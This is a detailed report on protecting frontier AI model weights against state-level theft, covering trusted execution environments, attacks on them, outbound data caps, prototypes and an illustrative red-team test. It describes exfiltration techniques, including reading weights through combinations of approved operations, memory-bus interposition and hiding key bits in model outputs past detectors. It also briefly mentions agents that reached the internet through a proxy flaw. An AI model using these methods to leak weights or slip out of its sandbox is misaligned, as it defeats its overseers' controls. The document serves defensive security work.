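The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive commands, such as those that involve the weights. A company can enforce this by splitting an encryption key between two custodians. Software creates a random number as long as the key and gives it to the first custodian. It then combines the key with that number, bit by bit, and gives the result to the second. Neither custodian can learn anything about the key from one part alone, but they can recover it by combining both.

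Governments have long applied two-person rules to nuclear weapons and some encryption keys. The NIST catalog advises organizations to consider rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two colleagues to plan a theft together. But if a state already has several agents in place, rotation makes it more likely that two of them will eventually be paired. If 1% of a large pool of custodians are spies, a random pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of consisting of two spies. Over 1,000 operations with new random pairs, the chance of this happening at least once is nearly 10%. Strict rules about what each pair may do would limit the damage.

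A company also has fewer ways to find a spy than a government does. Thiergart and colleagues limit private vetting to sources that a company can lawfully use, and a private employer's investigator cannot search intelligence files. The draft considers government help, which could include classified contracts or information sharing. Government clearances would not cover all staff, because in the United States they generally require citizenship and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Governments also have spies among people they have cleared, so better background checks would reduce the risk but not end it.

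In RAND's work on protecting research ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cleared staff, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and possibly on-site living quarters for the highest level. One level lower, they include mandatory vacations, because some frauds come to light only when somebody else takes over the job. They expect these rules to change how a company operates and to need years of preparation. They also expect protecting ideas, which people can carry in their heads, to restrict daily work more than protecting weights would. But researchers on the SL5 Network would know many of those ideas, so a company that wanted to protect both would have to consider similar rules.

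Researchers who dislike strict security conditions can move to a competitor. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories recruit people who expect such conditions, while AI companies would have to introduce them to existing staff. A few days in a test facility would not show how many people would leave after a year. Companies could instead reduce the number of people who need access, as Comer and Young did in their design.

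### Inspecting hardware and suppliers

A supplier can defeat all of these measures by delivering an altered device. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example by checking that they reject unsigned firmware. Critical parts also need physical inspection, such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, before use and periodically afterward. Inspectors checking for counterfeit electronics already compare parts with one known to be genuine. This works only if the company can get a trustworthy reference part, and a chipmaker may not want to share its design.

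Checking a sample works well against widespread tampering and badly against a few altered devices. If a fraction p of the devices is altered and inspectors check n at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

MIRI's formula assumes that inspectors never miss an altered device they examine. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to check 29 devices if 10% were altered, but about 300 if 1% were. A state might need only one altered device in the right place, and a sample of 300 from 10,000 devices would have only a 3% chance of including it. The company should therefore inspect every device at a few critical points, such as the outbound limiter and the link encryptors, and check samples elsewhere.

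The most thorough inspections destroy the equipment. According to MIRI, a rack costs about $4 million, so taking apart ten could cost tens of millions of dollars per inspection. X-rays are cheaper and leave the device usable, but they could miss a very small change inside a chip.

Buyers can also make tampering harder by ordering through separate channels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this at their highest level, so that a state that has compromised one channel does not reach every part of the company. Separate channels are practical for cables, servers and network devices with several makers. They help much less with leading accelerators, because a company may have only one suitable supplier.

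The US government has more experience securing supply chains than AI companies do. Its Trusted Foundry program provides vetted sources of chips, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to be useful only for some components. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the Commerce Department work with other agencies to map the supply chains of AI data centers, and that it discourage companies from buying components from China. Such a map could show that two apparently independent suppliers buy the same part from one factory, which a company might not discover from its own contracts.

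## Keeping weights secret inside the chips that use them

Guards and shielded walls keep most people away from the servers, but a thief may still control a server inside the building through a software flaw or an altered part. The weights can stay secret even then if the server handles them only in encrypted form and the chip that decrypts them blocks outside access to its memory. Chipmakers already sell hardware that does some of this. It slows the server by a few percent and offers real protection against hackers, but it was not designed to resist someone with physical access to the machine.

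### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains how to run a model on a computer whose operator cannot read the weights. The method relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, and the usual debugging tools do not work inside it. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement identifying the device and the software it is running.

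Suppose a company keeps a one-terabyte model in encrypted storage and wants a server to answer queries with it.

1. The server starts a small loader program inside a TEE. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that changes if anybody alters the code.
2. The loader creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the loader has the private key that decrypts it.
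3. The hardware puts the fingerprint and the public key into an attestation and signs it with a secret key that is supposed to stay inside the hardware.
4. The loader sends the attestation to a key server, which holds the key to the weights. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are in order, it encrypts the weight key with the loader's public key and sends it back.
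5. The loader copies the encrypted weights into the TEE, decrypts them there and starts the model.
6. A query arrives encrypted. The TEE decrypts it, computes the answer and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

A large model runs on accelerators, which are separate from the server's main processor (the CPU), so the protection has to cover both. An accelerator with its own TEE can decrypt the weights itself, while the CPU only passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU can decrypt the weights and encrypt them again before sending them to the accelerator's TEE, but then a thief who breaks into the CPU's TEE can get the weights without attacking the accelerator. Builders can also connect an accelerator without a TEE to a CPU's TEE, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data travels between the two unencrypted.

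The design assumes that an attacker may control every server, network and storage account outside the TEE, but is much less capable of attacking the TEE itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list hardware flaws and physical access among the risks a builder inherits from suppliers, and say some of these may be out of scope. They also quote an industry group's definition, under which a TEE should make an attack no longer economically or logically worthwhile. That goal is reasonable against criminals, but less so against states, which do not need to make a profit.

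The paper covers only inference and leaves out training, backups and the links between accelerators. In an ordinary cloud service, the model's owner, the user and the operator of the machines are separate parties who need protection from one another. In a company's own weight enclave, the company fills all three roles, so the TEE mostly protects the weights from the company's own staff and from anyone who has taken over their accounts.

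### Protecting a small key and a small program

Encrypted weights are useless without the key, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic let the company keep them in less secure storage. This could undermine a cap on outgoing data, because a thief could copy the encrypted terabyte from that storage at full speed and then steal the key from the enclave. The key is small enough to get through the cap almost at once. So the company has to guard the encrypted files almost as carefully as the unencrypted weights, or be very sure that the key cannot leave the enclave. A thief without the key can also keep the encrypted file for years and wait for a flaw in the encryption or a powerful quantum computer.

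A cloud company's key service is the most convenient place to keep the key, but someone who took over the developer's administrator account there could find the encrypted weights, change one access rule and decrypt them. A developer that runs its own key server avoids this risk but has to build the server securely and check attestations correctly. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's 2024 report calls for a key that the TEE itself creates and stores, so the key server would have to run inside the TEE too.

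Storing the decryption key is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The key might then exist only in the memory of a TEE that must stay on, and a long power cut would make the encrypted weights unreadable. Keeping copies of the key in other TEEs would solve that problem but give a thief more targets. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key server only when a model has to load.

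The loader needs just as much care, because an attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still contain a bug or a back door that leaks the weights. A well-designed loader is small, contains no secrets, works with many models and rarely changes, so a company can audit it thoroughly. Auditors also need to know that the running program matches the source code they read. Two teams can check this by building the program separately and comparing the results, provided the build process always gives the same output. When somebody finds a flaw in the loader, the company must remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise a thief could start the old version, which would still pass attestation and receive the key.

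A TEE also hides problems from its operators. *AI Security Priorities* reports a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Its list of obstacles includes monitoring tools that do not work inside the protected area and uncertainty about how to investigate an incident without looking inside. Attestations from different makers also lack a common format. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into commercial services, which may make some of these problems easier for later builders to solve.

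### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around it. The accelerator itself must control which parts of its memory the server can reach. It must block the server's access before decrypting any data, and finish encrypting the result before restoring access. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet this requirement, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU.

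Data traveling between accelerators must be encrypted too, and the accelerators must verify one another's identity without relying on the server. Each needs an identity key installed at the factory and secure storage for its other keys. Each must also accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This stops a hacker from installing altered firmware, but it also makes the manufacturer's signing key a valuable target for a state.

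The demand for tamper protection goes furthest beyond current products. It covers every place where data is unencrypted, including the accelerator's computing cores and memory, and the chip might have to erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Access rules keep unauthorized software out but don't stop someone who can read the memory cells directly. The GPU reads the weights throughout its calculations, and decrypting them every time would slow it down too much. This memory is in the same package as the GPU, so tapping it is probably much harder than tapping a server's ordinary memory, which plugs into slots.

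Each program that runs on the accelerator must have a valid signature, including the small ones that carry out individual calculations. Even so, a thief who controls the server may be able to steal the weights by combining approved operations. For example, accelerators routinely multiply a grid of weights by a list of numbers. If the list is a 1 followed by zeros, the result is the first column of the grid. A thief who could request these products and see the raw results could move the 1 to each position in turn and read out all the weights without running any unsigned code.

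Current commercial chips have no mechanism against this. The draft's two remedies are an approved order of operations and larger merged programs. Merging would be a problem for researchers who study how a model works internally, because it hides the intermediate results they need. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either remedy is feasible for this research.

### What newer hardware changes

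Nvidia has made the most progress on links between chips. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes Blackwell servers, the HGX B200 and B300, that encrypt traffic among up to eight GPUs. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected group to a full rack of 72 GPUs, which Jain and colleagues call the largest so far. The rack should have enough memory to serve a model of several terabytes without sending any weights outside the protected group.

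A large training run needs many racks, however, and Nvidia's confidential mode does not encrypt the links between them. A builder would have to encrypt those links some other way. Every machine in the run also has to support the confidential mode, because one that doesn't would expose the data it handles.

Blackwell GPUs still rely on the CPU. Before a GPU receives any secrets, Nvidia's attestation service checks a report from the GPU together with measurements from an AMD or Intel TEE. The key to the weights then goes to a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Intel's TDX Connect provides a faster encrypted connection between Intel's TEE and one on a GPU, but the GPU still needs the CPU. Vera Rubin protects a larger group of GPUs together, but this does not by itself make them independent of the CPU or harder to tamper with.

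| SL5 draft's demand | Nvidia's products | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory-installed identity key | Each GPU has a signing key that software cannot read | Attestation still includes the CPU |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | Blackwell's isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU | A thief who defeats the CPU's TEE may get the weights |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Up to eight GPUs in HGX B200 and B300; a full rack in Vera Rubin NVL72 | Links between racks |
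| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted | Weights are unencrypted in GPU memory, and physical attack is outside the threat model | Nearly all of it |
| Defense against harmful combinations of operations | None | All of it |

### The cost in speed

The confidential mode slows a model down mainly because the CPU and GPU have to encrypt what they send each other. Each batch of work the CPU sends adds a small delay, so many small batches slow the model more than a few large ones. Attestation happens once, when the system starts, and does not delay individual queries.

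Nvidia measured how much the confidential mode slowed an HGX B300 server handling between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The server ran Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the mode reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 2.0% to 7.5%. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the loss was 1.0% to 3.6%. The average over all 14 combinations was about 4%, twice the 2% in the company's headline. A site that needs 1,000 GPUs without this protection would need about 40 more at the average loss and 80 more at the highest.

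Nvidia does not state how many of the server's GPUs it used. The weights take up about 400 gigabytes, more than one of these GPUs can hold, so the test must have used at least two. Nvidia ran this test on hardware it sells. It also tuned the software specifically for this mode, so a company with different software could lose more performance.

Academic measurements suggest a larger slowdown, at least in waiting time. Jain and colleagues cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, for an added delay of roughly 10% to 20%. At least one of them tested Nvidia's H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. These figures don't necessarily contradict Nvidia's, because a server can handle nearly as many requests while each user waits noticeably longer.

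Builders can't use either result to predict the overhead across several racks, or in training, where accelerators exchange far more data. The SL5 draft's other requirements could also add more overhead than encrypting the links does. For example, nobody has published the overhead of checking the order of every operation on a frontier model.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Server processors with TEEs encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips, so someone who taps the connection should learn nothing useful. In 2025 academic researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with a small device between the memory and its slot.

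The main assumption that failed was about how these processors encrypt memory. To save time and space, they encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. An observer can therefore tell when a value repeats, which the researchers showed can be enough to recover secrets. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of two of the attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

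*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could carry out such attacks for less than $1,000 with secondhand parts. People who rely on TEEs had also assumed that the attacks required an expensive laboratory, and earlier research put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

| Attack | Systems affected | Cost of equipment | Source for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Less than €50 | KU Leuven, whose researchers took part |
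| WireTap | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Between $50 and $1,000, a range that also covers Battering RAM | Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Less than $1,000 | Chuang and colleagues |

TEE.fail matters most for confidential inference. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that signs attestations from a fully up-to-date Intel machine, which let them forge attestations for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer. This worked without breaking the GPU because the check relied on the CPU's attestation, which they could now forge. A key server that trusted such an attestation would send the weight key to the thief. An accelerator that could prove its own identity and decrypt the weights itself, as the SL5 draft requires, would remove this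 weakness.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) cites a report that the attack takes three minutes. A state could meet both conditions by bribing a technician and exploiting a software flaw, so together they are a modest obstacle at the SL5 level.

Intel and AMD both replied that their TEEs are not meant to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a report by researchers from KU Leuven and other universities. Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier position on WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD does sometimes fix physical flaws it considers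 out of scope. For example, it released updates for another such flaw in December 2025 (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption in processors that customers already own. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, which made it resistant to this type of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Server versions gave up that variation to protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* notes that Intel has discontinued the older design, partly because of its performance, and concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic in 2026.

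In the meantime, operators can restrict which machines receive secrets. Chuang and colleagues describe systems that accept attestations only from individual processors known to be in a secure place. A company with its own weight enclave could record each processor it installs and give the list to its key server. The server would then reject attestations signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. A key stolen from a listed machine would still work, so this protection depends on the guards, the two-person rule and the inspections that keep unauthorized devices out of the servers.

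Some attacks on attestation don't require physical access. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* showed how to extract a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. Milan is an older generation, and the paper does not demonstrate the attack on newer ones. Still, a key server should be able to reject a whole generation of processors quickly, and the company would then need enough other machines to keep working.

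TEEs can stop a hacker who has taken over the server's software, which is a common way to steal data. But RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5 also require a TEE to resist physical attack, and these server processors don't. A builder who uses them has to rely on the building and staff to prevent physical attacks.

### Alternatives from research

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve on current chips. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research architecture for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, comes closest to meeting the SL5 draft's requirements for chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, it demonstrated confidential computing without a trusted CPU. The accelerator controlled access to its own memory, and its firmware checked the sequence of operations. The project is evidence that these two features are feasible, but AI companies cannot buy it. A company that uses Nvidia chips would need Nvidia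 to adopt the same ideas.

CloakLM, from June 2026, is working software for ordinary GPUs that tries to make stolen memory contents useless without encrypting them. AI software normally stores weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each part belongs. CloakLM scatters the weights and can rearrange them periodically, while the software that runs the model keeps track of their true order. It also fills the connection between the CPU and the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

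Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with three models of 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, they reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of copied weights in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when it rarely rearranged the weights, but it added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. If that rate held for a terabyte, loading would take about 18 extra minutes.

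Another test simulated an attack in which a thief listens to the connection between the CPU and the GPU. It replayed transfers recorded in software because no physical listening device was available. The target was a small image classifier, not a language model. The accuracy of the reconstructed copy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

CloakLM is poorly suited to stopping an SL5 attacker, who could easily wait eight minutes. The thief in the memory test tried different orders until the model worked. The paper does not test a more skilled thief, who might instead look for statistical patterns that show which pieces belong together. CloakLM also assumes that the server's own software is trustworthy, whereas confidential inference does not. Jain and colleagues say they want to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. CloakLM may be most useful to a company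 that rents GPUs without a confidential mode, or as an extra layer of protection on GPUs that have one.

The secure weight module proposed in *AI Security Priorities* is the most ambitious of these ideas, and it does not exist yet. It would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, but those do much simpler work than running a large AI model. *AI Security Priorities* lists the chip, its protective enclosure and its interface as separate research projects, and estimates that the complete module is several years from production.

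Unlike a GPU, the module would have no operating system and could not run arbitrary programs. One part of its memory would hold the weights and another would hold queries and answers, with only fixed paths between them. A thief on the server would therefore have no way to combine operations in harmful ways. Because the module would have only a few simple functions, it would also be a better candidate for formal proof than a modern GPU, but it would be unsuitable for training and for research that changes the model.

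The model may also be too large for one module. A one-terabyte model is larger than the memory of any current GPU, so a module would need far more memory than a GPU has, or the company would have to split the model among several modules. The links between those modules would then need the same encryption and identity checks as the links between GPUs.

Even a perfect module could not prevent distillation, because it would still have to give answers. *AI Security Priorities* suggests withholding the model's intermediate reasoning, adding noise to the numerical outputs and watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to limit this leakage reliably for many uses of AI.

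## What prototypes show to be ordinary engineering and what is new

Engineers have tested most defenses for model weights one at a time. At least three organizations say they are now combining several defenses in one system: the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit Intelligence Security Laboratories, and Anthropic. Only Anthropic has reported running workloads on what it built, and it has not published its measurements. The evidence that a requirement is ordinary engineering therefore still comes mostly from tests of individual defenses and from experience in other fields.

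### Who is building whole systems

The SL5 Task Force planned early on to build prototypes as well as write standards. Its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, said the project's expected results included prototypes of security measures for whole clusters and proposals for research partnerships with US government agencies such as DARPA.

The fullest description of the current project, a mock SL5 data center, is on a recruitment page of MATS, a research training program. The Task Force writes there that it will build the prototype "this year", apparently 2026, together with frontier AI labs. Staff biographies on the same page say that prototyping has begun. The planned work includes:

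- building an air gap and measuring how productive researchers are behind it
- going to the data center to test its physical components
- designing simple custom hardware where necessary
- developing methods for red teams that imitate an SL5 attacker

All of this work has been announced, but the Task Force appears to have published no results from it, and its scale is unclear. Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* describes the group's work as writing standards, creating proofs of concept and advising labs, but a proof of concept could be a single device on a bench.

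Even less is public about Intelligence Security Laboratories, a philanthropically funded nonprofit in Washington, DC. On F4 Fund's site, it describes its work as "implementation-driven R&D" with a fail-safe approach "closer to avionics or reactor control than enterprise software". It is developing highly secure clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration* in the newsletter multipliercg. It too appears to have published no design or test results.

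The comparison with reactors suggests designing the system to end up in a safe state when parts fail. An outbound limiter built this way would cut the connection if it lost power. The weights would stay protected, but researchers would lose their access until somebody repaired the device. The SL5 draft does not resolve the same problem for its link encryptors.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's project began in February 2026 as one of several "moonshot" ideas. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, the company wanted a very small mock research environment to learn what its main workflows would look like under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. The plan covered isolated networks, "green lines" for limited remote connections, and matching physical security.

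In May, Anthropic postponed the deadline for a component list and preliminary cost estimate from May 15 to September 30 because it preferred to spend the effort on improving its existing security. It added that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, and studied the systems that would take longest to adapt for work behind an air gap. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It said other work had kept it from concentrating on matching physical security.

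This is the best public evidence that a frontier developer has tried to work under something like SL5 conditions, but it is thin. Anthropic did not say how much slower the work became, which workloads it ran, how large the environments were or whether anyone attacked them. The company redacts parts of its public safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason to hide a network layout, but a weaker one to hide a figure such as a 20% loss of researchers' time.

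Anthropic also plans to put inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future", although it expressed doubts about isolated networks in May. It may have changed its mind, or it may consider inference much easier to isolate than research. Anthropic doesn't say which in the update.

Some ideas on the February list would have answered other open questions in the SL5 draft. One proposed pilot would have limited staff to using models through an API, a fixed interface for sending requests, even for research and training. Another would have tried continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs. Anthropic chose neither for its two projects.

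### Government and commercial pilots

In January 2026, the British government announced a research program involving its technology department, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked companies and researchers for information on eight areas, including one-way and filtered links between networks, confidential computing, and monitoring of the fast connections between chips. The government said it would use the replies to shape "near-term technical pilot activity" in a controlled environment. No pilot results appear to be public yet. In the United States, Rosen and Covino's small inference pilot is still a proposal, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping for its own inference site.

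Companies have gone further with ordinary commercial products. In December 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic launched a service that runs Claude models inside customers' own data centers. The customer supplies the building, power and network connection, and AWS installs and operates the equipment (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). AWS promises "zero operator access", meaning neither its staff nor Anthropic's can see the customer's data. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user.

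This suggests that inference isolated from the people who run the machines is becoming an ordinary commercial product. It is poor evidence about SL5, because the promise protects the customer's data. Protecting the weights from someone who can open a server in the customer's building is a different task, and each new site that holds a copy of the weights gives a thief another place to try to steal them.

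### Sorting the requirements

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart asked which practices governments already know and which would not carry over directly to AI companies. The British program asked respondents to label each technology as a concept, a prototype or deployable today. Neither scheme covers the common case in which every part is on sale but nobody has shown that the parts work together around AI chips. The table therefore uses four classes, which describe how much is known about building something, not how well it would stop a state.

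| Requirement | Class | Evidence for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| Data diodes | Routine use elsewhere | Government laboratories use them, and suppliers have sold related equipment for decades |
| Secure rooms and two-person rules | Routine use elsewhere | US agencies build rooms to ICD 705; governments use two-person rules for nuclear weapons and some encryption keys |
| Two link encryptors in a row | Routine use elsewhere | The NSA has a "Rule of Two" for commercial equipment that protects classified data |
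| Outbound limits | Parts exist, combination untested | Anthropic already limits outbound data, as Rinberg and colleagues note; no public test of a hard cap around a working research enclave |
| Air-gapped AI research | Parts exist, combination untested | Anthropic has run workloads in prototype environments, without matching physical security or published figures |
| Signed code in a research setting | Parts exist, combination untested | NIST's catalog already contains approved-software lists and code signing; the ban on interactive coding comes from Thiergart and colleagues |
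| Shielding with dense cooling | Parts exist, combination untested | Existing enclosures reach 100 decibels at higher frequencies; MIRI's design for AI racks exists only on paper |
| Accelerator-controlled memory | New hardware or software needed | The Ascend-CC research project demonstrated it; Nvidia's Blackwell still depends on the CPU |
| Defense against harmful combinations of operations | New hardware or software needed | Ascend-CC checked sequences in firmware; commercial chips have no equivalent |
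| Detection of malicious training data | Open research problem | Thiergart and colleagues call the best available methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers |
| Training across enclaves with couriered disks | Open research problem | Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative method |

Some of these placements are debatable. Outbound limits could count as routine, because Anthropic has used them since 2025 and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* calls them one of the most straightforward and effective defenses. That paper describes a server that only turns queries into answers in a consistent format, so an operator can measure how much data it needs to send and set the limit just above that. Researchers' needs, however, change from week to week, and nobody has published how they cope with a hard cap.

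Accelerator-controlled memory could arguably go one class higher because Ascend-CC worked. But a builder cannot add it to a purchased Nvidia chip, so someone still has to design and manufacture a chip that includes it. Merging operations into larger verified programs needs no new chip, but it would be a large new piece of software for any company that does more than inference.

Whether shielding is ordinary engineering depends on whether the Task Force chooses the full rack specification or a reduced one. Under a reduced specification, a shielded and cooled rack might be an ordinary purchase within a few years. The full specification also requires strong shielding at low frequencies, for which MIRI provides no evidence.

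Of the defenses against malicious data, only detection goes beyond ordinary engineering. A company could build a perfect staging area, quarantine and record of which software checked each file, and still admit a poisoned dataset. Paired link encryptors are also easy to install but may not stop a state.

The table leaves out staff vetting because the main obstacle is legal. A prototype could show how many hours the interviews take, but it could not give a company access to intelligence files.

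### Simple devices that disrupt the work around them

An ordinary device such as a data diode can create an unusual system. Programmers constantly install packages, which are pieces of software that other people have written. An installer normally queries a server for the available versions, selects one and downloads it. It cannot send that query through a diode that only lets data in, so staff outside have to send in a complete copy of an approved package library on a schedule. If they refresh the copy weekly, a researcher who needs a newly released package will wait three and a half days on average, plus the time for screening.

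A diode would also have blocked the path that OpenAI's agents took to the internet, through a flaw in the proxy that fetched their packages. They could still have left messages for each other in the internal library if it let them write files. Diodes are routine equipment, but a research network that depends on one is among the untested combinations.

New types of data, such as images or video, can cause similar trouble for a text-only enclave that worked well under a low cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* warns that the extra bandwidth they need greatly increases a thief's chance of success if the servers that hold the weights have fast connections to the servers that combine text with other media. It suggests limiting transfers between internal systems as well as traffic leaving the site. The company would then have two caps to set, and a mistake in either could slow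 the service or open a route for theft.

### Hard demands that shrink with the workload

Some requirements are easier to meet when the system has to do less. Comer and Young accepted intermittent service and fixed software in their inference design, so they didn't need a way to sign new research code many times a day. Anthropic's plan to isolate inference before research fits the same pattern.

A company can also reduce how much data leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a covered model could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. Suppose the plan takes 1,000 tokens and the finished code would take 50,000. At two bytes per token, a 16 kB/s cap would let through eight plans per second, but only one program about every six seconds. This approach helps little if the weaker models write code that doesn't work and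 repeatedly need more instructions from the covered model.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a stricter version in which the strongest model never sends out text. A weaker "gateway" model responds to the user and sends questions to the strong model, whose replies are limited to a fixed number of bits. At ten bits per exchange, the figure in the paper's title, the same cap would allow 12,800 exchanges per second, compared with 16 ordinary 500-token answers. The company could therefore set a far lower cap. But users would get a much weaker service for any task in which the gateway model cannot make good use of a few short hints, and writing long programs may well be such a task.

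A requirement can also become less strict because the builders learn what they need from it. Anthropic's other moonshot was a prototype for checking which weights produced an answer. The company first called this "provable inference", and a standard written in February might have required proof. After building the prototype, the company renamed the work "inference verification" because it had concluded that several methods could give high assurance and that the original name suggested too narrow an approach.

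Restricting a site's workload moves some problems elsewhere. For example, a site that only runs inference can leave the detection of poisoned training data to the developer who trained the model. The specification for such a site should therefore state the workload it assumes, so that nobody later adds fine-tuning or video and relies on the old test results.

### An illustrative test for a small enclave

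The following design is an illustration with invented thresholds, and nobody has published or run it. A real team would choose its own thresholds and write them down before the test, because it is tempting to excuse a bad result afterward.

The enclave contains two servers with eight GPUs each. They run an open model that takes up 400 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Anyone can download it, so a red team can try to steal it without risking a valuable secret. Twelve researchers use the enclave for a project they would have done anyway. They query the model, direct agents that write code for experiments, and do small fine-tuning runs.

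To set the outbound cap, the team assumes a thief could shrink the file eightfold, to 50 gigabytes. The sixteenfold result in the compression research was for weights stored at 16 bits. For theft to take at least two years, the cap must be about 0.8 kB/s, or 400 tokens per second. Twelve agents each writing 80 tokens per second would need 960, so some answers will have to wait when many agents write at once.

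Each step lasts two weeks and adds one measure to those already in place.

| Step | Measure added | What the team records | Result that would force a change in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Tokens per second, waiting times, experiments finished, staff hours | None; this is the baseline |
| 1 | Confidential mode and encrypted links | Loss of throughput and added delay | A loss above 10%: set a speed target for chipmakers and allow time to meet it |
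| 2 | Outbound cap | Time that answers spend waiting; share of the cap used by logs | A typical wait above 10 seconds: restrict outputs to short plans, or accept a faster theft |
| 3 | Signed code only | Hours from a correction to the next run; reviewers' hours; idle chips | A typical repair above one working day: define a quicker signing route for small changes |
| 4 | Air gap and staging area | Time to bring in software and data; planted poisoned files caught and missed | Researchers bringing in files by unapproved routes: set a maximum waiting time for approval |
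| 5 | Shielded rack with normal power and cooling | Chip speed at full load; signals outside the rack before and after repairs | Chips slowing from heat, or shielding below 100 decibels after repairs: revise the cooling design, the maintenance rules or the shielding level |

Five measures that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, which would take 64 weeks to test. The six steps in the table cover six of these combinations. The team then starts from the full set and switches off one measure at a time. This adds only four combinations, because switching off the shielded rack would repeat step 4. Repeating the baseline at the end shows how much the researchers improved through practice. The whole test takes 22 weeks.

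Twelve people are enough to detect only large effects. Suppose a researcher finishes ten experiments in a typical week, with a standard deviation of four. Each two-week period provides 24 researcher-weeks, so the standard error of the difference between two periods is 4 × √(2/24), or about 1.2 experiments a week. A change would have to be about twice that, nearly a quarter of normal output, to be distinguishable from chance. Waiting times and chip speeds could be measured much more precisely, because the servers handle thousands of requests a day.

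The red team works on weekends, so that its attacks don't distort the researchers' figures, and recorded queries are replayed to give it cover. It gets administrator access to the servers, as a state might. The team counts every byte of the model that reaches the outside and notes the route it took. It also applies a rule, recommended by Rinberg and colleagues, that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. A message that doesn't match counts as a leak even if nobody can tell what it contains.

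Detection of small secrets needs a separate score. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a check on a model's answers that staff can consult after every response without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. In tests on four models, the check quickly caught every simulated attack that ignored the random seed. But some attacks that used the seed hid a few hundredths of a bit in each token and went undetected for 250 responses.

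At 0.03 bits per token, a thief in the example enclave could send 12 bits per second. Sending the compressed model would take about 1,000 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 21 seconds, hidden in about 17 answers of 500 tokens. If the red team gets a planted key out this way, a lower cap will not help much, and the specification would have to require storing such keys in hardware that the model's server cannot read.

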